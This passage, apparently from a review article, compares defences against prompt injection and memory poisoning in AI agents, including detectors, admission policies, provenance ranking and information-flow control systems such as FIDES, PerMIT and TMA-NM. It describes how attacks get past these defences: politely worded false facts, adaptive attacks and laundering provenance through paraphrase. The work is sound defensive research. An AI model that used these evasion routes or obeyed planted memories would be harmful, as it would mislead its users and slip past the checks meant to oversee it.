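After retraining, CommandSans caught more attacks and its false-alarm rate fell from 45 to 8.7 per cent, while PromptArmor did slightly worse. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brought no meaningful improvement and that the weakness is structural, which is fair for PromptArmor but too harsh on CommandSans. Still, every version of every detector missed more than half of the fact-like content.

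What an alarm is worth depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a share *p* of all inputs is malicious, and a detector flags a share *t* of the malicious inputs and a share *f* of the harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

PromptArmor catches 67.7 per cent of attacks (*t* = 0.677) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless inputs (*f* = 0.01). If 1 input in 100 is malicious, then among 10,000 inputs it catches about 68 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 99 harmless inputs, so about 41 per cent of its alarms are correct. If only 1 in 1,000 is malicious, it catches about 7 of the 10 attacks and wrongly flags about 100 harmless inputs, so only about 6 per cent of its alarms are correct. Someone whose assistant reads 200 emails a week might tolerate two false alarms a week, but a company that processes a million messages a day would have to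 deal with about 10,000 a day.

By the same formula, retraining PIGuard could make it less useful. If 1 input in 100 is malicious, retraining lowers the share of alarms that are correct from 54 to 8 per cent, because it adds far more false alarms than correct ones.

These shares are rough. The published percentages are consistent with a test on 300 harmless inputs, so PromptArmor's false alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean three false alarms. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. If 1 input in 100 is malicious, the share of alarms that are correct could then be between about 19 and 77 per cent.

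Torres and colleagues tested two of the same detectors on their poisoned emails and calendar invitations. DataFilter caught none of them. PromptArmor, running on a GPT model, caught 85 per cent of the messages written as orders but only 6 per cent of those that stated a false fact or made a polite request. They noticed that the model tended to flag messages as injections when the language was authoritative.

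Pulipaka and colleagues had more success detecting documents that contain an instruction to save something. They had language models scan documents before the assistant read them and locate the planted text so that the software could remove it. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 at locating this text. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of six models. Given a random poisoned document and a random clean one, the best probe for each model rated the poisoned one more suspicious 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

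Only someone with access to a model's activations can use a probe, which excludes most customers of a closed model. A probe trained on one model did no better than chance on another until the researchers aligned the two models' representations. The probes learned to detect documents carrying a particular kind of attack, so their scores don't measure whether they would detect a plain false statement.

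### A detector that watches tool calls

A detector that ignores the incoming text also failed because attacks are rare. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested whether an agent's tool-call log could reveal an attack. The detector looks for a memory lookup followed by an action that sends something out. In tests where the agent could get the attacker's content only through a logged memory tool, all 289 successful attacks contained this sequence.

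Legitimate work also triggers the detector, for example when an agent looks up a client's address and then writes to the client. Across 13 models and 4,160 trials, the detector's false-alarm rate ranged from 24.7 to 57.6 per cent. If 1 per cent of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Leong then added a check on the recipient. That check alone flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two checks together still flagged 45 per cent.

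Leong had recommended the detector as a first-stage filter in an earlier version of the paper, and withdrew the recommendation after these results. A classifier based on the same idea had scored 0.99 out of 1 at separating successful attacks from failed ones, but a defender needs to separate attacks from ordinary work.

The detector also depends on how the agent is built. If the software automatically loads memories into the context window, as HERMES does, the log shows no memory lookup. A developer can fix this by logging such loading as a separate event, but that would not reduce the false alarms.

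### Telling the model not to save what it reads

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that work through the text the model sees:

- Plain instructions in the system prompt tell the model not to form memories from instructions in outside content.
- Optimised instructions serve the same purpose, but an automatic search has refined their wording against evasive attacks.
- Marking wraps outside content in tags that label it untrusted, with a strict reminder not to save anything from it.
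- The combined defence uses marking and the plain instructions together.

The researchers ran the fixed attack from their main experiments, then an adaptive version developed with access to the defended prompt. The table shows the share of false preferences, beliefs and personal details that each model saved, first under the fixed attack and then under the adaptive one. Without a defence, the fixed attack had planted between 64 per cent (Sonnet) and nearly 100 per cent (GPT-5.5) of these false items.

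| Model | Plain instructions | Optimised instructions | Marking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
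| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

The same plain instructions stopped every attack on Gemini but almost none on GPT-5.4. The optimised instructions kept every rate at or below 6.2 per cent against the fixed attack, but the adaptive attack raised Kimi's rate to 64.6 per cent and DeepSeek's to 25.2 per cent (the paper's text gives 21.8 for DeepSeek). Results were similar for memories meant to change an agent's actions. With optimised instructions, for example, Kimi's rate rose from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent.

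In many cells the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which means only that the search for a better attack failed. A real attacker could use whichever works better, so the higher rate in each cell is the safer one to rely on. By that standard, every model except DeepSeek had at least one defence that kept the rate below 4 per cent. But the best defence for one model could be a poor one for another. GPT-5.4 needed the optimised instructions, which failed on Kimi. The combined defence worked best on Kimi but let through about a quarter of the attacks on GPT-5.4. Pulipaka and colleagues did not combine marking with the optimised instructions, which would be an obvious next test.

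To check whether the instructions made the models less useful, the researchers directly asked the models to save things, and found that they could still do so under both kinds of instruction. A harder case is when a user asks the assistant to remember the flight times in an attached itinerary, because the user wants them saved but the assistant has been told not to save outside content.

### Policies for admitting entries

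Torres and colleagues take the decision away from the agent. Their defence, AM-Sentry, intercepts each candidate entry and has a separate language model judge it under one of three policies. The lenient policy asks only whether the information might be useful later. Under the middle policy, the judge gives four scores between 0 and 1: *o* for how identifiable and close to the user the source is, *r* for the reliability of the information, *t* for the type of content and *u* for its likely use. Ordinary code then calculates

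usefulness = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

vulnerability = *t*(1 − *o*)

and saves the entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability below 0.6.

The scoring guide may explain why this policy is weak. It gives an instruction a type score of 1, a preference 0.5, contact details 0.1 and a fact 0. Even if the source is completely unknown (*o* = 0), a preference has a vulnerability of only 0.5 and contact details only 0.1. The vulnerability rule can therefore reject instructions from a stranger but not false facts. Only the usefulness rule could reject those, but false information, such as a new address for a colleague, can look useful.

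Under the strict policy, a judge model scores each entry on seven items, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. The policy rejects an entry if its score for potential harm is too high, and otherwise combines the other scores. A second model then looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first.

Torres and colleagues measured the share of poisoned messages that each policy saved, using the politely worded messages that were hardest to detect. For comparison, A-MAC, an existing policy designed only to keep useful memories, saved 84 per cent on average. The lenient policy saved nearly everything on Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 97 per cent on GPT-5.4-mini and about 80 per cent on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The middle policy saved at least 70 per cent on GPT and Gemini and hardly helped on DeepSeek. The strict policy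 reduced the average to 15 per cent on these three models, but the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B could not apply the checklist reliably and saved 77 per cent.

AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the assistant retrieves them. A judge removes entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, carry instructions from an untrusted source, or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted outsider. With the strict policy and this screen together, fewer than 12 per cent of attacks changed the assistant's behaviour on the three larger models, and 20 per cent did on Llama. Without a defence, an average of about 60 per cent did.

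Usefulness fell only modestly in their tests. For assistants using the A-Mem memory system, the strict policy or the retrieval screen lowered the similarity between the assistant's answers and reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1, on several models. The drop was larger on Llama, because even the lenient policy made it reject many legitimate entries. On GPT, the assistant generally chose tools more accurately under stricter policies. The test sensibly included legitimate changes, such as extended deadlines, which a policy that restricts updates might block. But it covered only one simulated working week, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. They also did not test against an attacker who knew about AM-Sentry.

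### Trust scores

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues give each candidate entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and save it only if the score is high enough. The score starts from a model's assessment of whether the agent's output is safe, relevant and correct. Further checks compare the answer with the known correct answer, look for dangerous code and search for known signs of poisoning. At retrieval, the system lowers the scores of older entries and leaves out any that fall below a threshold.

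The researchers sent 101 malicious requests to a health-records agent protected in this way. With GPT-4o-mini, none of the 23 candidate entries scored above 0.4, and the defence rejected them all, including the harmless ones. This kept out the poison but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the defence accepted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82, about two thirds, were malicious.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues recommend calibrating the threshold carefully, but this probably would not have helped with Gemini. In their results, every accepted entry scored exactly 1.0 and every rejected one 0.4 or less, so any threshold in between would have given the same result. The judge scored the 54 malicious entries highly even though they all contained a phrase of the kind that the paper's input filter looks for. The abstract nevertheless refers to defences missing "subtle attacks".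 The researchers conclude that the defence worked as a "confidence filter" and not as a security filter.

Lowering the scores of older entries would not have separated genuine entries from poisoned ones either, since all of them began at 1.0 and would have lost trust at the same rate. A real health system also could not use one of the checks, because it requires knowing the correct answers in advance.

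### False statements that pass a working screen

A defence can detect injections well and still fail completely against false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory system built by Karunanidhi's own company. Aegis first checks the format of each new entry, then searches it for passwords and other sensitive data, applies rules that recognise injections, and in some cases uses a language model to classify the text.

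The full screen caught 83 per cent of a sample of 250 injected instructions from InjecAgent. The rules for recognising injections caught none of them. Before the language model stage, the screen caught 155, all through the search for sensitive data, because the attacks contained text that looked like login details.

Karunanidhi also tested ten screening configurations, including one with no protection, on harmless sentences containing words typical of injections. Two detectors built on an older type of language model flagged 43 per cent of these sentences. The full Aegis screen and Claude Haiku 4.5 acting alone as a judge each flagged 3.5 per cent. Haiku alone caught 93 per cent of the InjecAgent attacks, more than the full screen, so the additional stages did not improve detection.

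For the poisoning test, Karunanidhi took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that tests whether an assistant can answer from long conversation histories. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a wrong answer in ordinary language, such as the wrong number of music playlists. Aegis refused none of these 360 entries. They made up 1.2 per cent of the memory, but the assistant's accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent.

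Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not help, because recognising a false statement requires knowledge that the statement does not contain. This holds for a screen that reads only the new entry. But in this experiment the true answer was already in memory, so a screen that compared new entries with old ones might have detected the conflict. It could not have determined which entry was right, but it could have referred the conflict to the user.

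### Comparing memories at retrieval

A-MemGuard, proposed by Wei and colleagues in 2025, aims to catch memory entries that look harmless on their own. When a request arrives, it retrieves several related memories and compares the reasoning each one leads to. For example, if most records of past refunds lead the agent to check the receipt but one leads it to skip the check, that record is suspect. A-MemGuard stores a lesson about the error separately, and the agent consults these lessons before later actions. Wei and colleagues report that this cut attack success rates by over 95 per cent with little loss of usefulness.

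Torres and colleagues object that the comparison cannot work on stores of plain facts. A record of a past task contains steps that the agent can compare with the steps in other records, but an email address contains no reasoning. If memory holds one true and one false address for a colleague, there is no majority to follow either. If they are right, A-MemGuard is limited to agents that learn from past tasks, which are also the agents that MINJA attacks. They note that research on defences has concentrated on attacks against such agents, so the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to an assistant that stores its user's mail.

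Checking whether memories agree also protects the user only if the attacker's entries are in the minority. In most of the AgentPoison tests, every entry the agent retrieved was poisoned. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues note that A-MemGuard needs direct access to the workings of the memory. Customers who use an agent through a vendor's programming interface may not have that access.

### Ranking down untrusted sources

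Aegis has a second defence that takes the source of each entry into account. It ranks entries by a weighted sum in which the main terms are similarity to the request, with weight *w*ₛ, and trust in the source, with weight *w*ₜ. The user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and content from tools, web pages and other agents has a value of 0. Leaving the other terms aside, an untrusted entry ranks below a trusted one only if its advantage in similarity is less than

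0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ.

Aegis shipped with weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, which gives a margin of 0.175. The false entries repeated the key words of the expected question, and their advantage over the genuine evidence was 0.32. Because this advantage exceeded the margin, the defence could not work, and a short calculation would have shown this beforehand. Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which increased the margin to 0.544.

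| What the memory held | No weight on source | Shipped weight | Higher weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine trusted entries and 360 false untrusted ones | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with about a fifth of the irrelevant entries also untrusted | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No false entries, but the entries containing the answers untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The percentages are the share of questions the assistant answered correctly. The higher weight helped when the untrusted entries were either false or irrelevant. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the system retrieved no entry containing the answer to any of the 120 questions. The assistant usually answered that it didn't know, which is better than a confident wrong answer. But an office assistant gets much of its useful information from other people's emails, so this setting could make it useless for work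 that depends on them.

With the higher weight, false entries still made up 8.8 per cent of what the assistant read in the table's first row, so the results do not quite support Karunanidhi's description of this weight as a hard exclusion of untrusted content. In the other two memories, it excluded all untrusted entries. Karunanidhi used one embedding model and one assistant, and a different embedding model could let more untrusted entries through.

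Karunanidhi concludes that no single weight favors trusted evidence and also keeps untrusted evidence when there is no other. The paper proposes, but does not test, a quota that reserves a limited share of the retrieved entries for untrusted content. A quota would prevent an attacker from filling the context window, but it would not help the assistant choose between a true email and a false one competing for the same reserved places.

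Another option is to retrieve the entry with a label and let the model decide how far to trust it. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on this option. Across five models, it found that agents followed a stored claim according to how confidently it was worded, not where it came from. They ignored a passive warning tag, and when ordered to actively distrust memory, they stopped making decisions at all. The paper recommends recording a claim with its original uncertainty and never letting a decision depend on a single memory. Either measure might have prevented the draft contract from being sent to a false address.

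### Twelve defences on the same cases

Most of these defences were tested against different attacks and on different agents, so their success rates are hard to compare. Gao and colleagues compared defences more directly using the 1,227 cases in *MemPoison*. Some cases plant one openly harmful entry. Others plant several entries that seem plausible separately and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together. Still others plant an entry that stays dormant until a particular task comes up. For eight of the twelve defences, the table shows how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted, averaged across ten models.

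| Defence | One harmful entry | Entries that combine | Dormant entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Ranking by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Input moderation from Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | 14.7% | 31.6% | 39.6% | 30.8% |
| Prompt Guard, an injection classifier | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
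| Memory sanitisation from Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model judging each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Combined defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The combined defence uses three complementary methods: source ranking, a check before saving and a filter for unusual entries. Source ranking does almost nothing against a single harmful entry, but it often breaks up a group of entries that the agent would have to retrieve together for the attack to work. The check before saving is much better at stopping an entry that is openly harmful. Dormant entries are the hardest for the combined defence to stop, and about one in seven still succeeds.

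Accuracy on tasks without an attack was 94.4 per cent with no defence, and none of the eight defences reduced it by more than about 1.5 percentage points. One of the other four, a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, reduced it to 61 per cent and barely affected the attacks. That filter was useful only after Gao and colleagues customised it.

Memory sanitisation did far better here than in its designers' own test, where it rejected everything with one model and stored mostly poisoned entries with another. Gao and colleagues used different attacks and their own implementation, and an average over ten models can hide such extremes. A developer could not predict from either test alone how the defence would perform in a particular agent.

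OWASP's Agent Memory Guard is an open-source tool that combines several of these ideas. It sits between an agent and its memory and checks reads and writes against a developer's rules. It also uses digital fingerprints, which can detect changes to an entry after the agent saved it, but not an entry that was false from the start. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Karunanidhi included the tool in their comparisons. The case for it rests on its design and on tests of similar checks, which have had mixed results.

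### Results that held across models and attacks

The most widely confirmed of these findings is that plausible facts are hard to catch. This was true of all four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested, of PromptArmor on emails, and of the 360 false statements that passed through Aegis. Retrained PIGuard is a partial exception. It caught the two kinds of content about equally often but missed more than half of each.

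A defence's success carried over much less well from one model to another. Plain instructions worked perfectly on Gemini and hardly at all on GPT-5.4, and AM-Sentry's strict policy failed on Llama. A developer who changes the model, or whose vendor updates it, therefore needs to repeat the tests. In tests by Torres and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, combining checks at saving and at retrieval gave the lowest attack rates, with little loss of usefulness. But neither team reports results against an attacker who adapted to the defence. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested such an attacker, one defence that had held the attack rate on Kimi to 6 per cent let through 65 per cent of attacks.

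## Defences that come with a proof

Nearly all the defences in those tests need a model or a filter to recognise bad content, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past them. With information-flow control, the software around the model labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. A fixed rule then uses these labels to determine which actions the data may influence, regardless of its wording. Because ordinary code applies the rule, its designers can prove properties that hold for every possible attack text, provided that the labels are right and the code matches the design.

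### Labels and rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks a value as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the software computes a value from several inputs, the result takes the most restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels,

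trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

{Ann, Ben, Carol} ⊔ {Ben, Carol, Dev} = {Ben, Carol}.

A summary of nine trusted notes and one stranger's email is therefore untrusted, and only Ben and Carol may read a text that draws on both documents. With a language model, the software cannot determine exactly which parts of the context window affected the output. The simplest solution is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read.

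Rules based on these labels then limit what the agent can do. A trust rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone determined it. A readership rule lets a tool send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

In the example of the colleague's changed address, the new address came from an unverified email, so it is labelled untrusted. The memory entry inherits that label, and so does the recipient field that the assistant fills in from the entry. The trust rule therefore stops the assistant from sending the contract. The readership rule stops it too, if the contract's label lists only the user and the colleague's old address. Both rules work without checking whether the new address is genuine, so they would also stop the contract if the colleague really had changed address.

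### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Under these rules, an ordinary agent that has read one outside email can no longer do much, because the email's label applies to its whole context. In 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a way round this. A second model with no tools reads the untrusted text, so the model that plans and calls tools never has to. The planning model refers to the text by placeholders, so it can tell the mail tool to forward "email 1" without seeing its contents. CaMeL and FIDES both build on this pattern, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

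CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, isolates the planner and attaches permissions, called capabilities, to data. It checks these against its policies before a tool runs, and it can ask the user to confirm an action. The design is meant to guarantee that text in an email cannot change the plan, although the text can still change a value that the plan uses. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, note that CaMeL's designers left formal verification for later work. They also cite AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks change as the agent works, on which CaMeL completed no tasks. That evaluation was automated, so it may understate what CaMeL can do when a person is there to confirm actions. But it will always be hard to plan before reading the data when the next step depends on what the data contains.

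FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, is more flexible. It replaces a tool result with a placeholder only if the result's label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context. It also lets the planner learn a little about hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the date and time into another placeholder, which the planner passes to the calendar tool. A malicious email could still produce a false meeting, but it could not easily make the planner send out files, because a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction.

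The formal guarantee for FIDES is explicit secrecy. Any sequence of steps the agent carries out would have the same effect on everything public if only the secret parts of the stored data were different, so the agent cannot copy a secret into a public place. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the choice of steps. An agent that emails a clinic only when a test result is positive reveals the result to anyone who sees that an email went out. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that covers such inferences, but it would forbid nearly all outgoing calls once the agent had read anything secret.

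They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. The table shows the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack, and the number of successful attacks in a separate test. The mean weights the four environments equally.

| Agent | Rules enforced | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
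| Ordinary | No | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES | No | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES | Yes | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

Enforcing the rules on an ordinary agent halved the number of tasks it completed, and FIDES recovered only about a fifth of the loss. FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Current models would probably do better, because both of these are now old and part of the problem was that GPT-4o confused the placeholders. Some failures will remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and a rule based on origin cannot allow that while blocking an attacker's instructions in the same file.

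The zeros also depend on how Costa and colleagues labelled the data and counted attacks. They labelled every field used by an AgentDojo attack as untrusted, but a developer could not know those fields in advance. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with rules on. Costa and colleagues discounted these after reading the records, partly because the benchmark counts some actions that their rules allow, such as sending a Slack message without a link. A zero therefore means that no attack broke the chosen rules, but the attacker may still have had some influence.

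### What happens to a label when the agent saves something

In the formal model behind FIDES, whatever a tool writes to a data store gets a label. But Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that FIDES discards its labels at the end of each run. If an agent summarises an untrusted web page and saves the summary, in the next session it finds only a note that it wrote itself, with no label marking the source as untrusted.

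Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering and describes three forms. The agent paraphrases the attacker's text into its own note, a trusted tool repeats the text, or several untrusted entries make the same claim and look like independent confirmation. Louck tested information-flow control that treats stored memory as clean. It did no better than having no defence, with 84 per cent of direct attacks and 68 per cent of laundered ones succeeding. Jiang and colleagues object that this result concerns one configuration and does not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. They are right, since a developer could store the labels along with the entries, but the result does show that this step is necessary.

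If an agent stores the labels and keeps consolidating its notes, its memory could also become almost entirely untrusted, because a merged entry takes the least trusted label among its parts. A useful system needs some way to let an untrusted entry support an action.

### TMA-NM: authority from origin

In Louck's design, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the model labels each entry by the channel it came through. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify actions. The agent's own notes can inform its answers, and entries from outside cannot justify any action. Anything derived from several entries gets the label of the least trusted one, even if the new wording looks harmless.

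An untrusted value can still lead to an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorises that particular action. The authorisation works once and covers a specific tool, value and amount. To send the contract to the new address, the assistant might need to find that address in both the staff directory and a separately maintained payroll system. If only the directory listed it, the assistant would have to ask the user. As Louck writes the rule, an untrusted email that repeats a correct address could also make the assistant ask the user, so ordinary email signatures might lead to many such questions.

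Louck proves three results about a small model of memory, each by having a program search every state the model can reach. The model has three entries and at most two sessions, and it requires two sources.

- If a defence decides from an entry's text, or from a derivation link that paraphrasing can remove, an attacker can get an untrusted entry to cause an action.
- The same is true if the system does not record origin when it writes the entry.
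- With origin recorded and the two-source rule in force, none of the 3,270 reachable states contains such an action, unless two sources or the user approved it.

The result about text and links assumes an attacker who can always paraphrase well enough, so it does not predict how often a real detector fails. The positive result is more useful, and Louck extends it to any number of entries and sessions by showing that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The program checked those steps in the small model, but Louck argues by hand that size makes no difference. The proof also assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly.

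In tests on eight models, none of 4,032 attacks on the protected agent succeeded, while 31.2 per cent succeeded on the unprotected one. Both agents completed 95.9 per cent of legitimate tasks. Each decision took 1.3 microseconds, against about two seconds for a language model judge. Without the route for confirmed values, task completion fell to 77 per cent. These results have two weaknesses. First, the monitor in these tests linked actions to memory entries by matching text, which Louck acknowledges an attacker could evade. A separate study that used the recorded origins instead also found no successful attacks. Second, Louck designed the legitimate tasks, including ones where trusted sources confirmed the outside information. It is unknown how often a real office has two independent sources, and this largely determines how often the agent would have to interrupt its user.

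### MemLineage: a signed history

Ouyang and Hou's design, MemLineage, attaches a digital signature to each entry, which proves who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. The agent's signature on a summary does not show that the source was honest, so each entry also lists the earlier entries it drew on. Each of these links has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for how much the parent entry *p* influenced the new entry *c*. On a scale from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), the new entry's level is

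trust(*c*) = max {trust(*p*) : *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ},

where τ is a threshold that the developer sets. The theorem follows directly. If a chain of links leads from an untrusted entry to *c*, and every weight in the chain exceeds τ, then *c* is untrusted too. A gate then refuses sensitive actions that depend on *c*, but the agent can still use it to answer questions.

The weights are hard to get right. Suppose a language model estimates the weight at 0.9 for the first summary and 30 per cent less for each further one. The weights are then 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With τ at 0.3, the entry keeps its untrusted label through four summaries and loses it at the fifth. MemLineage then treats the entry as trusted, its default when no link is strong enough. Ouyang and Hou describe this default as conservative but admit that it is also the most permissive for the gate.

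A safer setting gives every item in the context a weight of 1. No recorded link then falls below the threshold, but a note may count as untrusted because of an unrelated web page. Developers can also make the gate refuse sensitive actions that are based on an entry with no recorded parents. In the paper's test, this blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had saved directly.

Signatures alone stopped one of three scripted kinds of attack, and the full MemLineage system stopped all three. In a small live test, GPT-5.3 Codex acted on a poisoned summary in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16 per cent. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. These times exclude the extra model call needed if a model estimates the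 weights.

Louck argues that derivation links are the wrong basis for trust, and reports that 47 per cent of laundered attacks got past a defence of this type. In that test, paraphrasing removed the link. The safer setting would prevent this as long as the system had recorded what the agent read. Attacks in which a trusted tool repeats the attacker's text are a stronger objection. Even when Louck made the defence refuse every entry of unclear origin, 74 per cent of these attacks succeeded, because the tool's output had a real link to a trusted source.

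### PerMIT: one gate for everything untrusted

PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, hides untrusted memory from the planning model. The planner receives only placeholders, while a reader model without tools searches the memory. Before a hidden value can reach a tool, a confirmation gate shows the exact value, its source and the tool. The user, or a language model acting on the user's behalf, then accepts or rejects the value. Accepting it creates a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

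The first of its two theorems, Action Integrity, guarantees that for every value that reaches a sensitive tool, the user either typed that exact value or approved it, character for character, for that tool. This holds for sessions of any length, whatever the planner does.

The other theorem, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs in which the user types the same things and all random choices and timings match, but the untrusted memory differs. If *D* is the full record of what the system displayed and what the user decided, and *B* is the agent's behaviour, then

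*D*₁ = *D*₂ ⟹ *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Hidden text can therefore change what the agent does only by changing something on that record. The theorem does not rule out harm from the displayed text.

Both theorems assume that labels reflect the true source, that stored entries never change and that the display is accurate. Action Integrity also assumes that users mean what they approve. Jiang and colleagues used Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, to check both theorems for a single user's memory. The check leaves out some batch handling and all sharing between users, and it cannot prove that a product's code matches the model.

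The gate would show the changed address and label it as coming from a tool's output. A user who believed the colleague had moved would approve it. The agent could then reuse the address with the mail tool in later tasks without asking again, because an approval is not tied to a task, a date or the rest of the message. TMA-NM's single-use authorisation avoids this but requires the user's approval more often.

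Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a poisoned email makes an agent leak private data in a later session. When each of the four main models checked its own gate requests, no attack succeeded. But even a gate that accepted every request let through only 0 to 10 per cent of attacks. The test therefore hardly challenged the verifiers, and Jiang and colleagues have not yet searched for attacks designed to get past them.

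Averaged over seven kinds of task, the four models scored 89 to 97 per cent when the gate's decisions were perfect and 83 to 93 per cent when the models checked their own requests. When checking themselves, they wrongly rejected 9 to 14 per cent of harmless requests, while two small verifier models wrongly rejected 8 to 32 per cent. On GPT-5.4, an unprotected agent with ordinary similarity search scored 99 per cent, and PerMIT with self-checking scored 83. PerMIT did better on Kimi K2.5, scoring 91 per cent against the unprotected agent's 68, probably because PerMIT's reader searches memory differently.

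Jiang and colleagues also prove a bound for memory that many users share. An entry becomes available without further confirmation once ten identities have endorsed it for a tool. Suppose the attacker controls two of them and honest reviewers catch a poisoned entry 60 per cent of the time. The entry passes only if the eight honest reviewers all miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07 per cent. If someone disputes the entry, a panel of 31 can reinstate it with 20 votes, which adds about 0.83 percentage points. The attacker's total chance of success is just under 0.9 per cent per attempt, and it rises if reviewers make the same mistakes, as agents running on the same model might.

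### A limit on corrupted passages

A different kind of proof needs no labels but assumes a limit on how many retrieved passages the attacker controls. RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. With a simple vote, for example, each corrupted passage can move at most one vote from the right answer to a wrong one, so *c* corrupted passages cannot change the result if the right answer would otherwise lead by more than 2*c* votes.

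On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary retrieval. For 38 per cent of the questions, RobustRAG's proof guarantees a correct answer whatever the corrupted passages contain, provided their number stays within the proof's limit. Ordinary retrieval has no such guarantee. RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent, so the guaranteed 38 per cent is a pessimistic minimum.

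The guarantee suits a large document collection better than a personal memory. Like A-MemGuard's comparison of related memories, it works only if genuine entries outnumber the attacker's. Later work on such guarantees is still tested under mild conditions. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) corrupts one of eight retrieved texts (20 per cent, rounded down).

### Outside the proofs

A program can implement a sound rule incorrectly. Trojan Hippo includes a defence that should block outgoing messages once the agent has read untrusted content, but on GLM-5, two of twenty attacks still succeeded with each of two memory systems. Jiang and colleagues traced this to the email search tool, which marked the session as untrusted in one record while the mail tool checked another. It is unclear from the logs whether poisoned memory triggered those messages. Louck guards against such errors by also testing the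 monitor's real code on every case in a limited set, such as 64 combinations of confirming sources. These tests can catch errors in the monitor, but if a tool reports the wrong origin, the monitor will still apply its rule to false information.

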